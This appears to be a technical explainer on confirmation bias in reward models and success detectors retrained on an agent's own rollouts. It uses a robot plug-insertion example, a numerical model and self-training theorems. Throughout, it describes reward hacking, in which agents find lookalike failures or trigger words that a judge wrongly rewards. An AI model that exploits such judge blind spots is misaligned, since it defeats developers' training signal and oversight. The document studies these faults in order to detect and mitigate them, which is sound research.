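# Confirmation bias when reward models and success detectors are retrained on an agent's own rollouts

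## How a judge comes to be trained on the agent it scores

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the scoring rule as a program, so developers train a second model to supply the score. Some developers keep retraining this scorer on the system's attempts, using labels that no person has checked. A scoring mistake can then become training data for the scorer. Retraining makes the scorer more confident in the mistake, and its scores lead the system to repeat the wrongly rewarded behaviour. Machine-learning researchers call it confirmation bias when a model fits its own wrong labels.

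Suppose a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket. A human operator would count an attempt as a success only if the plug ended up fully seated, which is the criterion for the plug task in *Event2Reward* (2026). Instead of an operator, this robot has a camera and a model that estimates the probability that the plug is in from the last image. On one attempt, the plug comes to rest upright and square on the rim of the socket, which looks like an insertion from the camera's position. The model outputs 0.7, above the training script's threshold of 0.6, so the script stores the attempt as a success. At the next update, the model trains on that image with the label "inserted".

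The scene is invented, but each part of it has a counterpart in real systems. In *Robometer* (2026), the software marks an episode as a success and ends it when the predicted success probability at the latest time step exceeds 0.6. *Contact Harness* (2026) reports that with a plug as small as Micro USB, the camera image is too blurry to show whether the plug rests on the correct surface or has jammed. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) describes how an episode enters the training set as a positive example when the robot's own check passes a peg that looks seated but is not. Nothing in the data marks that episode as a failure.

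### The loop

The agent is the system being trained to act, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions or text. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, recorded as a trajectory, an answer or a video. A judge is any learned model that scores rollouts. Most judges are either reward models, which give a graded score or a preference between two outputs, or success detectors, which predict whether the agent completed the task, usually as a probability. A true label comes from a source one can treat as correct, such as a person's careful inspection or a reference answer. A false positive is a failure labelled as a success, and a false negative is a success labelled as a failure. A lookalike failure, such as the plug on the rim, is a failed rollout that resembles a success closely enough for the judge to accept it.

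With these words the loop has four steps.

1. The agent acts and produces rollouts.
2. The judge scores them.
3. A labelling rule attaches a label to each rollout and puts it into the judge's training set.
4. Training updates both models, the agent towards high-scoring rollouts and the judge towards the labels.

The new agent then acts, and the new judge scores it. In the plug case, steps 2 and 3 are the same because the detector's verdict is also the label. They can also be separate, and whether they are matters a good deal, because the score affects the agent immediately, while the label changes the judge and therefore every later score.

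Systems differ in how directly the agent's behaviour feeds into the judge's training. *RLAnything* (2026) also uses the agent's trajectories as the reward model's training environment. Each step of a trajectory has an estimated quality between −1 and 1, and the reward model's reward is that estimate multiplied by its own label for the step, so it is rewarded for agreeing with the estimate. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), the reward model labels a stock of existing answers and retrains on them for several rounds before it guides the training of a language model. Its errors can reinforce themselves over these rounds, but it never trains on the language model's new behaviour.

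Freezing the judge would remove the loop, and Huang and colleagues describe a frozen reward model as the standard approach for language models. Developers retrain the judge partly because the agent changes. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that early rollouts fail through coarse mistakes and later ones through subtle defects that are hard to pin down, so a critic fitted to the early mistakes gives redundant or even misleading feedback on the later ones. (This critic writes diagnoses and does not assign the score, but a scoring model faces the same shift.) Developers also retrain because the surroundings change. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training robots with a person standing by, points out that developers usually fit a visual success classifier before the robot starts learning and then leave it unchanged. New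 lighting can then cause the classifier to misjudge the same task. Because the classifier stays fixed, the person's confirmations expose some of its errors but don't correct any.

The remaining reason is cost. Huang and colleagues stress that human preference labels are scarce and expensive. The agent produces rollouts anyway, so labeling them automatically seems to provide free data for retraining.

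However, a frozen judge can remain useful. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) defends using a frozen critic as the sole source of reward for a language model, on the ground that it can still rank right answers above wrong ones as the policy changes. Whether a judge needs retraining therefore has to be measured in each system, and probably depends on how far the agent's behavior moves from the judge's training data.

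### What the term means

The phrase "confirmation bias" came into this literature from work on image classifiers that learn from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) describes a model that acts as its own teacher, generating targets for the unlabelled pictures and then training on them. Those targets may well be wrong. If training gives them too much weight, the penalty for departing from them outweighs the penalty for misclassifying the labelled pictures, and the model stops learning new information.

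*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) defines confirmation bias as "Overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels predicted by the network", a definition that later work tends to echo. A pseudo-label, here called a self-label, is a training label taken from the prediction of the model being trained. According to the paper, this overfitting makes the model more confident in its wrong predictions, and the model then tends to resist later change.

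Their account of the training loss shows why a handful of true labels may not be enough to prevent this. The loss is a sum of two parts,

loss = N_l × (average loss on true labels) + N_u × (average loss on self-labels),

where N_l and N_u are the numbers of examples of each sort. When N_u is far larger, fitting the self-labels dominates. With 500 labelled pictures out of 50,000 and batches of 100, a batch contains about one true label. Now put the plug into this sum. The detector gave 0.7 and the stored label is 1, so training pushes the score for that image upwards. Only true labels on similar images would push it down, and there may be none. (Arazo and colleagues also tested remedies, which belong with the experiments on classifiers.)

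Confirmation bias has a broader meaning in psychology. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand, and stresses that it is mostly unwitting. In machine learning, the term refers only to fitting wrong labels. A detector fits whatever targets the training script supplies, right or wrong, and has no stake in whether the plug is in. The biased seeking of evidence in Nickerson's definition also has a mechanical counterpart, but that is a different fault and needs its own name.

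### Where the label comes from

The labels in step 3 can depend on the judge entirely, or hardly at all.

Dependence is greatest when the judge labels its own training data. Huang and colleagues first train their reward model on human labels for 15% of the data, and the model then supplies every further label itself. A confidence threshold keeps only the labels for which the model's score is far enough from undecided. In one phase, a pair of answers qualifies if the model scores one above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. The threshold cannot remove a confident mistake, because the score it checks comes from the model that made the mistake.

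The dependence is even greater when the judge and agent are the same network. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) describes methods in which the judge is the agent's own model, given an evaluation prompt. Training then reinforces exactly the errors that the judge fails to detect.

A majority-vote label comes from the agent itself, which answers one problem several times and has its most frequent answer counted as correct. *Co-RL* (2026) gives the rule used by a method called TTRL, in which an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose eight attempts at a sum give 12 five times and 15 three times, and the right answer is 15. Then five wrong rollouts earn the reward and three right ones earn nothing. The vote replaces a separate judge here, but the same labels can also train one. In *CoVerRL* (2026) a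 single model serves as both generator and verifier. The votes provide draft labels, the verifier filters out answers that look consistent but wrong, the remaining labels train the verifier on contrasting examples, and then both roles update together. This is meant to produce cleaner labels as the verifier improves and better votes as the generator improves. But if the majority is wrong and the verifier agrees with it, the error would enter the training of both roles.

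Labels can also come from a weak check, a source outside the judge that is easy to run but fallible, such as a script, an incomplete test or another model. Bedi's weak check for a simulated robot is a success flag computed only from joint sensing. He keeps it separate from the true outcome, which he reads from the simulator's record of the object's position. An outside signal can also serve as a filter. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains its reward model only on the reward model's own scores that are consistent with the rollout's outcome. Retraining the judge does not make a weak check worse, which is its major advantage over a self-label. But retraining does not fix the check's errors either, and an agent that drifts toward behavior the check wrongly passes will fill the training set with false positives.

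Human confirmation depends least on the judge, though not as little as one might expect. In the robot system of Zhang and colleagues only an explicit confirmation by the operator creates a positive label. If the classifier alone fires, the robot still receives its reward, yet the frame goes into the classifier's training set with the label 0. This blocks what the authors call a positive self-labeling loop, and the plug on the rim could not enter as "inserted" unless the operator made the same mistake. The price is false negatives. Operators forget, confirm late, or never get the chance because the classifier has already ended the episode. Zhang and colleagues write the relation as

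Pr(confirmed | image) = q(image) × Pr(success | image),

where q is the chance that a person confirms a success that has occurred. If q is the same everywhere, the labels still rank images correctly from unlikely to likely success. If operators confirm less often in one scene or one phase of the task, even the ranking can go wrong. For this reason the authors claim agreement with the operator's confirmations as their aim, and not an unbiased estimate of success.

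Whoever labels the rollouts, the judge's training data depends on its own earlier scores, because those scores shaped the agent, and the agent's behavior determines which rollouts there are to label.

### Three faults that look alike from outside

An agent can exploit a judge even when the judge is never retrained. In *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018) trained a detector on images from a camera in the robot's hand. They fixed the detector before reinforcement learning began, so its mistakes could mislead the agent but never entered its own training data. The robot received its reward when the detector's output exceeded 88%, and agents occasionally found positions that met this threshold without an insertion. The researchers suspected that this happened because the policy received the detector's internal features as input.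 They added a second detector, whose features were hidden from the policy, and required both detectors to register success.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as Δ = r* − r̃, the true value of an output minus the score it gets. Reward hacking is training that shifts the agent towards outputs whose score is high while their true value falls. If the plug on the rim has a true value of 0 and a score of 0.7, the gap is −0.7. With a fixed judge, the gap for that image stays at −0.7 however often the agent reaches that state.

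Retraining the judge on its own wrong label changes the gap itself. The score for the same image might rise to 0.9, widening the gap to −0.9. This is what Arazo and colleagues call confirmation bias, and it can happen without exploitation, for instance when the judge relabels a fixed stock of old videos. In a full loop, each fault worsens the other, because exploitation supplies many lookalike failures and retraining raises their scores. Wang and colleagues list this mutual adaptation as a separate force and say that it often stabilises blind spots instead of removing them.

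Narrowing is the loss of variety in the labelled data, so that the judge is no longer trained on the cases that would correct it. This can happen even when every label is right. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason and recounted by Nickerson, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and must find the rule behind them. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test the guess only with triplets such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is "increasing numbers", every test gets a truthful yes, and they never discover that their guess is wrong. A robot that has come to approach the socket from one side only, under one lamp, gives its detector similarly narrow data. The detector can then become worse at recognising failures that have long been missing from that data.

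The average score during training does not distinguish these faults, because it rises under exploitation, can rise under the other two, and also rises when the agent is improving. Two checks used together would be more informative. The first is to set aside a panel of varied rollouts with true labels at the start and have every version of the judge score it. The second is to inspect by hand some of the rollouts that enter the judge's training set. If the judge is fixed, its panel scores cannot change, and exploitation appears as a growing share of failures among the rollouts it accepts. If the judge is fitting its own errors, inspection reveals wrong labels, and the panel's failures that look like successes score higher from one version to the next. If the training data has only narrowed, the labels pass inspection but errors on the panel increase, especially for the kinds of failure that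 have dropped out of recent data. In that case correcting labels would not help, but putting varied failures back should.

The panel is limited to failures that were known at the start. Scoring a new lookalike failure with the earliest version of the judge can show whether retraining caused the error. If that version already accepts the failure, the flaw was there from the beginning and the agent has found it, but if only later versions accept it, retraining introduced the flaw. *Unlocking the Critic* uses a similar method, applying one frozen critic to rollouts from successive stages of training. A drop in accuracy then cannot come from a change in the critic, which, in the paper's words, "was handed a population it was never fitted on".

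## A small numerical model of the loop

This example uses invented numbers to show how wrong labels become entrenched and how the labelled data become less varied. Suppose that 20% of the plug robot's first rollouts are successes, 10% are lookalike failures with the plug on the rim, and 70% are plain failures with the plug far from the socket. The judge gives every rollout of the same kind the same score, which is also the probability that it accepts the rollout: 0.9 for successes, 0.6 for lookalikes and 0.05 for plain failures.

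Training changes the agent's mix of rollouts by one rule:

new share = old share × acceptance rate ÷ average acceptance rate.

Kinds that the judge accepts more often than average grow in share, and the rest shrink. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derive a rule of the same form for image generators retrained on the outputs that users pick. They replace the acceptance rate with e^(r(x)), where r(x) is the reward of output x. Their formula is exact only when users choose among very many candidates. With K candidates, no share can grow more than K-fold in a round.

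### While the judge stays frozen

In the first round the products are 0.18, 0.06 and 0.035. Dividing each by their sum, 0.275, gives the second row of the table.

| Agent updates | Successes | Lookalikes | Plain failures | Judge accepts | Lookalikes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 27.5% | 1/2 |
| 1 | 65.5% | 21.8% | 12.7% | 72.6% | 1/3 |
| 2 | 81.1% | 18.0% | 0.9% | 83.8% | 2/9 |
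| 3 | 87.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% | 86.1% | 4/27 |

The lookalike share more than doubles at first, but only because the share of plain failures shrinks. The ratio of lookalikes to genuine successes falls from the start, since each update multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. After three updates the agent succeeds 87% of the time, even though the judge's flaw is unchanged.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a general condition for this kind of recovery. They define J as the judge's acceptance rate on good answers minus its acceptance rate on bad ones. For the share p of bad answers they obtain

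dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. Only J can change sign, so it alone decides the direction. If J is above zero, errors in the reward slow the learning down without changing where it ends. At zero the agent drifts, and below zero the bad answers take over. When Rad and colleagues flipped rewards artificially while training a small language model on Python tasks, accuracy on held-out problems reversed direction where J crossed zero.

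In the plug example, J falls from 0.78 to 0.50 and then 0.33, although the judge has not changed. It falls because lookalikes make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so the judge accepts 12% of failures at the start, 40% after one update and 57% after two. J cannot drop below 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so learning continues. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report a similar measured decline in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. One checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one, though this was measured outside reinforcement learning.

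### Retraining on yes-or-no labels

After the first agent update, we retrain the judge once on its own verdicts. We use hard self-labels, which round each score to 0 or 1 with a cutoff of 0.5, so successes and lookalikes get a 1 and plain failures get a 0. Under the usual log loss, the pull on a score s from a label y is proportional to y − s, so a lookalike with a score of 0.6 and a label of 1 moves up towards 1. We assume that training continues until the scores match their labels. The judge then accepts every success and every lookalike, and no plain failure.

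At the next agent update, the plain failures disappear and successes and lookalikes grow by the same factor, so the mix becomes 75% successes and 25% lookalikes. The judge accepts everything, so its measured success rate is 100% when the true rate is 75%, and further rounds change nothing. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop of this type converges to the kinds with the highest reward, in the proportions those kinds had at the start. Only successes had the highest reward before the judge was retrained, but retraining gave lookalikes the same reward.

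In the terms of Rad and colleagues, J is now zero. Learning also stops for a mechanical reason. GRPO, a common training method for language models, compares each rollout's reward with its group's average, so a group whose rewards are all equal gives no gradient, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

The earlier the judge is retrained, the more error remains. If it had been retrained before the first agent update, the ratio would have stayed at 1/2 and true success at 67%. After two updates, they would have stayed at 2/9 and 82%.

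The tie is also fragile. If retraining leaves the reward for successes at 0.99 and for lookalikes at 1, the ratio of lookalikes to successes grows by about 1% each round, and lookalikes outnumber successes after 110 rounds. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the update rule to noisy raters with differing tastes. It shows that without some fixed reference data, a small change in the reward can lead to a very different final mix.

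If the judge initially accepts lookalikes with probability 0.4 and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the first agent update gives 71% successes, 16% lookalikes and 14% plain failures. Retraining, which made the error permanent in the original example, now removes it by rounding 0.4 down to 0, and only successes remain at the next update.

The two judges began with similar flaws, 0.1 on either side of the cut. With a frozen judge the difference would only have affected the speed, since the ratio would have shrunk by a factor of 4/9 instead of 2/3. Hard self-labels push an error to one extreme or the other, and the side on which it starts decides which. (The rounding is essential to this. A script that drew each label at random, yes with probability 0.6, would produce labels that average 0.6 and exert no net pull.)

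Developers do train reward models on hard self-labels. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, use them for pairs of answers and warn that training on all of them would leave the final model performing identically to the initial one. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, show why this can happen in a linear classifier whose weights have no size limit. Multiplying all the weights by a large number fits the classifier's own labels as well as possible, which makes it more confident without changing any of its verdicts. A benchmark that counts verdicts would show no difference, but the agent's reward would change, because a lookalike that used to earn 0.6 on average now earns 1.

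### Softer labels and filters

A soft self-label uses the judge's own score as the target. For a lookalike, label and score are both 0.6, so the pull y − s is zero and the judge does not change. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that a model already minimises the loss on its own soft labels. In the plug example, soft retraining on every rollout is therefore the same as freezing the judge, and the lookalikes continue to fade.

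Real training doesn't follow this model exactly. When Kumar and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on its own labels for images that rotated a little further at each step, soft labels still improved its accuracy slightly, to 44%, while hard labels raised it to 84%. Each rotation was small enough that most of the classifier's labels were right, and rounding mostly right labels to 0 or 1 is useful.

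Many methods fall between hard and soft labels. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) recommends soft labels, arguing that hard ones hide the model's uncertainty and worsen the accumulation of errors. Its soft labels have a temperature τ and become hard as τ approaches zero. The simplest form of this sharpening raises each class's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales. With τ = 1/2, a lookalike score of 0.6 becomes 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds, while a score of 0.4 becomes 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04. The error approaches the same extremes as with hard labels, but takes more rounds to get there.

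The script could also discard doubtful cases by dropping all scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Lookalikes then get no label, whether they start at 0.6 or 0.4. Successes still rise to 1 and plain failures still fall to 0. If lookalikes stay at 0.6, their ratio to successes falls by 40% per round, which is faster than under the frozen judge. The confidence threshold of 0.8 that He and colleagues use would have the same effect here, because it excludes a lookalike scored at 0.6 but keeps a plain failure, which is labeled "no" with confidence 0.95.

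But this good result requires the lookalikes' score to stay at 0.6 while the judge trains on successes that look almost the same. If that training raises the score to 0.71, the filter accepts the lookalikes as successes, and further retraining raises their score to 1.

### Three routes to narrowing

Failures can vanish from new rollouts. Under the frozen judge, plain failures fall from 700 per 1,000 rollouts to 127, then 9, then fewer than one. In the fortunate version of the example, where lookalikes start at 0.4, only successes remain at the end, all correctly labeled "yes". A judge trained only on these rollouts could fit them perfectly by accepting anything, including a plug on the floor. The missing failures cannot return within the model, because the update rule multiplies old shares and a share of zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues find the same barrier in their equations.

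Filters can remove the cases the judge needs to learn from. After the first agent update, filtering out the band from 0.3 to 0.7 removes all 218 lookalikes from the 1,000 rollouts. The remaining 782 all have correct labels, but the judge never trains on a lookalike.

One class of success can also come to dominate the data. Suppose the robot starts with equal numbers of successes from the left and the right, and the judge accepts left-hand successes with probability 0.9 and right-hand ones with probability 0.8. Each update reduces the ratio of right-hand to left-hand successes by a ninth, so after 20 updates there is less than one right-hand success for every ten left-hand ones. Ferbach and colleagues observed this effect when they retrained an image generator on images selected by a fixed classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The proportions of the ten classes became increasingly unequal.

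The same thing can happen to the labels, as it did when the retrained judge came to accept every rollout. Arazo and colleagues discourage this in image classifiers with a penalty that grows as the model's average prediction moves away from equal class shares. Equal shares are a poor target for the plug judge because a quarter of the rollouts are failures, and the penalty would push it towards rejecting half. The penalty also wouldn't identify which rollouts had failed.

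Keeping old data in the training mix restores variety more directly. Zhao and colleagues stabilise their loop by adding a fixed reference distribution in every round. (For choices among K candidates, their proof requires a reference weight above 1 − 1/K, which is more than half even for pairs.) If a fifth of the plug agent's training data always comes from the starting mix, the agent settles at about 80% successes, 5% lookalikes and 15% plain failures with the frozen judge, and at 57%, 29% and 14% with the judge that had hardened its error. Plain failures return in both cases. But the hardened judge does not distinguish lookalikes from successes, so the old data move the ratio of lookalikes to successes from 1/3 back to the original 1/2. Restoring variety therefore does not correct the wrong labels, and here it increases their number.

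### How much a true label has to weigh

Suppose that a person inspects a random 5% of the rollouts after the error has hardened, when 250 of every 1,000 are lookalikes. The sample of 50 contains 12.5 lookalikes on average, and these get the true label "failure". The other 237.5 keep the self-label "success". When a single score has to fit conflicting labels, log loss is lowest at their weighted average. If a correction has weight w and a self-label has weight 1, then

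lookalike score = 237.5 ÷ (237.5 + 12.5w).

At equal weight the score is 0.95, which the next cut at 0.5 rounds back up to 1, so the error remains despite the inspection. To bring the score below 0.5, each correction must weigh more than 237.5 ÷ 12.5 = 19 self-labels. With w = 20 the score drops to 0.49, and the same rounding now labels the uninspected lookalikes as failures, which removes the error.

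With a margin this thin, success depends on chance. A weight of 20 works only if the random sample of 50 contains at least 12 lookalikes, and more than a third of such samples contain fewer.

The weight can be raised by making true labels a larger part of each batch, as Arazo and colleagues do, or by changing the loss. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) does the latter. With n inspected and m uninspected examples, ordinary self-training gives an inspected example the coefficient 1/(m + n), and the paper's loss gives it 1/n. In the plug example that is a factor of 1,000/50 = 20, just over the required 19. The method also subtracts, with the same coefficient, the loss that the inspected examples would have had under their self-labels. For the lookalikes this makes

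250 × loss(yes) − 20 × 12.5 × loss(yes) + 20 × 12.5 × loss(no) = 250 × loss(no).

The self-labels cancel, so on average the judge trains as if someone had inspected all 250. Because of the subtraction, seven lookalikes in the sample are enough to bring the score below 0.5, and only about 2% of samples contain fewer than seven. *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) states the general property that the corrected loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss.

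That guarantee depends on the inspected rollouts coming from the same distribution as the rest, but the distribution keeps changing as the agent trains. Fifty true labels left over from the first round would cover only five lookalikes on average, compared with 250 self-labelled lookalikes now, so each would need a weight above 50 to outweigh them.

Self-labels make up 95% of the training set in the plug example, but true labels can have a larger share. In one run by He and colleagues, self-labels made up between 44% and 57% of the training set, depending on the round.

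### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is generalisation between cases. The example gives each kind of rollout its own score, whereas a neural network shares its parameters among all of them. Training on twelve corrected images might lead the network to detect the gap under the plug, and a weight far below 19 would then be enough. It might equally lower the score of real insertions. The weight of 19 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a real detector would need.

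The model also omits exploration. A real agent finds new behaviour, including failures that the judge accepts more readily than successes. Even under a frozen judge, such failures would become more common relative to successes each round, instead of less. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. The damage from a trigger depended on how often the agent produced it at first and how much extra reward it brought. According to the survey, nobody has yet extended the analysis of Rad and colleagues to errors that depend on the response and that an agent can learn to exploit.

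The update rule narrows the data less than some real training methods do, because it keeps two equally rewarded kinds of success in their original proportion. In the equations that Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO, the more common kind grows until it replaces the other entirely, so the data could narrow even with a perfect judge.

Finally, the example uses exact averages, while real training uses small samples. Rad and colleagues calculate that the resulting fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of rollouts per task. Selection outweighs these fluctuations in the long run where the judge separates successes from lookalikes, but after the tie it no longer favors either kind. If the agent then trains by imitating a limited number of accepted rollouts in each round, chance alone will eventually eliminate one of the two kinds. With lookalikes at 25%, there is a one-in-four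 chance that only lookalikes remain.

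## What theorems about self-training say

The numerical model left out generalisation, which can let correct labels on some images fix a wrong label on a similar one. Several theorems give conditions under which this happens, and others limit how fast errors grow when it does not. These theorems are about ordinary classifiers or voting language models, not a judge whose scores train the agent that produces the judge's training data, so each result has to be checked against that case.

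### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that a model trained on another model's labels can become more accurate than those labels without training on any true labels. In their setting, one classifier, the labeller, labels a large set of images, and a second, the student, trains on the result. Training penalises the student for disagreeing with the labels and for inconsistency, which means giving different answers to an image and to slightly altered versions of it. Two images are neighbours if small alterations can turn both into the same image.

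The theorem needs three assumptions.

- Fewer than a third of the images in each true class have a wrong label.
- Each class expands. If V is any set of images that makes up no more of class i than the largest mislabelled share in any class, then P_i(neighbours of V) ≥ min{c × P_i(V), 1}, where P_i is the share of class i and c is greater than 3.
- The classes are separate. Small alterations change the true class of at most a share μ of all images.

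Under these assumptions

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × labeller's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

c must be larger than 3 because at c = 3 the first factor is 1, so the student might be no better than the labeller. For classes shaped like round Gaussian clouds, the paper obtains c = 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class. With c = 6, the student's error is at most 4% if 10% of the labels are wrong and μ is zero.

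The proof counts how often the student disagrees with its training labels. Suppose that 10% of a class is mislabelled and c is 6. A perfectly consistent student that keeps all these errors must also be wrong about their neighbours, which make up at least 60% of the class. It then contradicts the correct labels of at least 50% of the class. If it corrects the errors instead, it contradicts only the 10% of labels that are wrong, so correcting them gives a lower loss.

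This argument depends on the penalty for inconsistency. Without it, a student could bring its training loss to zero by copying every label, including the wrong ones, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a script that only fits the judge to its own verdicts. Even with the penalty, repeated rounds need not remove all errors. If each student labels the data for the next one and the assumptions continue to hold, applying the bound repeatedly lowers it only to 2cμ/(c − 3), which is 4μ for c = 6.

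Scattered errors fit the assumptions well, but a compact cluster of lookalike failures does not. If a detector rejects one good insertion in ten because of random camera noise, each rejected image has many correctly labelled neighbours. The images of plugs on the rim, however, resemble one another, and the detector accepts them all. Let V be the set of these images. V has hardly any neighbours among the other failures, because a plug lying on the table looks nothing like one standing on the socket. So c is close to 1 for V, and no correctly labelled failure is near enough to lower the detector's score for these images.

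The closest images outside the cluster are real insertions, for which "success" is correct, so consistency between neighbours supports the error instead of opposing it. The overlap also increases μ. If small alterations could turn every lookalike into an insertion and vice versa, μ would be 30% in the first batch of the worked example. The error bound always multiplies μ by more than 2, so it would exceed 60%.

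Agent training increases the share of failures that are lookalikes. In the worked example, this share rises from 12.5% to 63% after one agent update, far above the limit of a third. Narrowing the range of failures can also break the expansion condition. Suppose tilted and half-inserted plugs form a chain of neighbours between the plug on the table and the plug on the rim, and the judge labels most of this chain correctly. As the agent improves, it stops producing these intermediate failures, so the cluster on the rim loses its correctly labelled neighbours. Keeping old failures in the training data would help here, even though it changes no labels.

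Wei and colleagues point out that stronger data augmentation (larger artificial changes to the images) enlarges neighbourhoods and so raises c. For the plug, this helps only if the changes preserve the evidence. Blurring the gap under the plug would give the lookalikes more neighbours, but the added neighbours would be successes.

### Drifting data

Kumar and colleagues analyse a classifier that assigns hard labels to each batch in a gradually shifting sequence and retrains on those labels. If the classifier were a judge of an agent's rollouts, each agent update would supply the next batch.

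They consider linear classifiers whose weights have a length of at most R, which corresponds to a margin of 1/R between the decision boundary and the data. Within each class, examples move by at most ρ between batches, and ρ is smaller than the margin. The proportions of the classes stay the same, and for every batch there is some classifier of this type with a low loss. The loss runs from 0 to 1 and also counts correct answers that fall inside the margin. With unlimited unlabelled data,

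loss after T steps ≤ β^(T+1) × initial loss, where β = 2/(1 − ρR).

(With n examples per batch, the bound adds to the initial loss a term that shrinks as 1/√n.) If the examples move by a fifth of the margin at each step, β is 2.5. An initial loss of 1% then gives a bound of 39% after three steps and 98% after four.

Kumar and colleagues construct sequences of batches on which the loss grows exponentially, so the exponential growth is not just an artefact of a loose proof. Their lower bound on the loss doubles every two steps, and an initial loss of 1% reaches 50% within fourteen steps. Without drift, the loss grows at most linearly, to T + 1 times its initial value after T steps. Even then, a single round of retraining can double the loss, which would have stayed constant if the classifier had been left alone.

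Well-shaped data can prevent errors from accumulating. If each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the class centres move slowly compared with the distance between them, and unlabelled data are unlimited, then a classifier that starts near the best one ends up as the best one for the final batch. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that self-training finds the minimum of its objective near the previous classifier.

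Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound in which the errors add up instead of multiplying:

error after T steps ≤ initial error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)).

Here "error" means the expected loss, Δ is the average distance between successive distributions, and O and Õ hide constants and logarithms. The theorem applies to models of limited complexity whose outputs change at a limited rate as the input changes, with a similar condition on the loss. Distance is how far examples must move on average, or a related average, whereas Kumar and colleagues use the largest movement. TΔ is the total length of the path that the data take. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of this work, explains the role of T as a trade-off in which each additional step brings more self-label error but also more data.

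The additive bound does not show that retraining is better than freezing the judge, even though it looks far more reassuring than the exponential bound. By one of the lemmas used to prove it, the error of any fixed classifier changes between two distributions by at most a constant times the distance between them. A judge that never retrains therefore has error of at most initial error + O(TΔ), which is the same bound without the sampling terms. The exponential bound does show an advantage for retraining in one special case. If a classifier starts with zero loss, the classes remain separable and data are unlimited, retraining keeps the loss at zero however far the data eventually move, while a frozen classifier can end up wrong about everything.

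A changing agent differs from drifting data in an important way, because the judge helps to cause the agent's drift. In a rotation experiment, the digits rotate in the same way whatever the classifier outputs. Training moves an agent towards rollouts that score well, including the judge's false positives, so the direction of the shift depends on the judge's mistakes. Sequences built to make errors grow exponentially are therefore more plausible for an agent trained towards high scores than for rotating digits.

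The exponential bound also assumes a different kind of drift, in which each image moves only a little and class proportions stay constant. Agent training often instead changes how common each kind of rollout is. The share of successes rises, so class proportions don't stay constant. When lookalikes replace plain failures, the largest movement within the failure class is the whole distance from a plug on the table to a plug on the rim.

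Kumar and colleagues tested this sort of drift with digits. At each of twenty steps, they replaced another twentieth of the nearly upright images with images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy on the rotated digits, about the same as the 33.0% from retraining on them directly. It reached 88% when the images were rotated gradually instead of replaced. The additive bound is better suited to agents because a slow change in the mix is a small shift when measured by an average distance. Developers could also keep Δ small by limiting how much the agent changes between retrainings, but the resulting guarantee would also hold for a frozen judge.

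### New human labels in every round

In these analyses, people label data only at the start. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) instead studies a training set that gains m new human-labelled examples and k examples labelled by the current model each round. Old examples stay in the set. The paper tracks the average of some statistic of the labels, which for a judge could be the share of rollouts labelled as successes. The bias is the difference between this average under the model's labels and under human labels.

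Their main condition is consistent calibration. A training procedure meets it with error δ if the statistic in the model's labels differs from the statistic in its training data by at most δ on average, whatever labels those data have. In every later round

bias ≤ (m + k)/m × δ.

Each retraining can add up to δ to the bias already in the training data, while new human labels dilute it. With 50 human labels and 950 self-labels per round, the long-run bias is at most 20δ. If each retraining adds up to one percentage point of bias, a judge could overstate the success rate by at most 20 points. With 200 human labels among 1,000, the limit is 5 points.

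The formula gives no finite limit when m is zero, but a more detailed version in the same theorem gives one for any given number of rounds. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 human labels and adds 1,000 self-labels, but no new human labels, in every round. After 100 rounds the limit is 5.2δ, because the original labels stay in the set and each new batch is a smaller share of it. If the script kept only the newest self-labels, every round could add another δ, and the limit would be 101δ.

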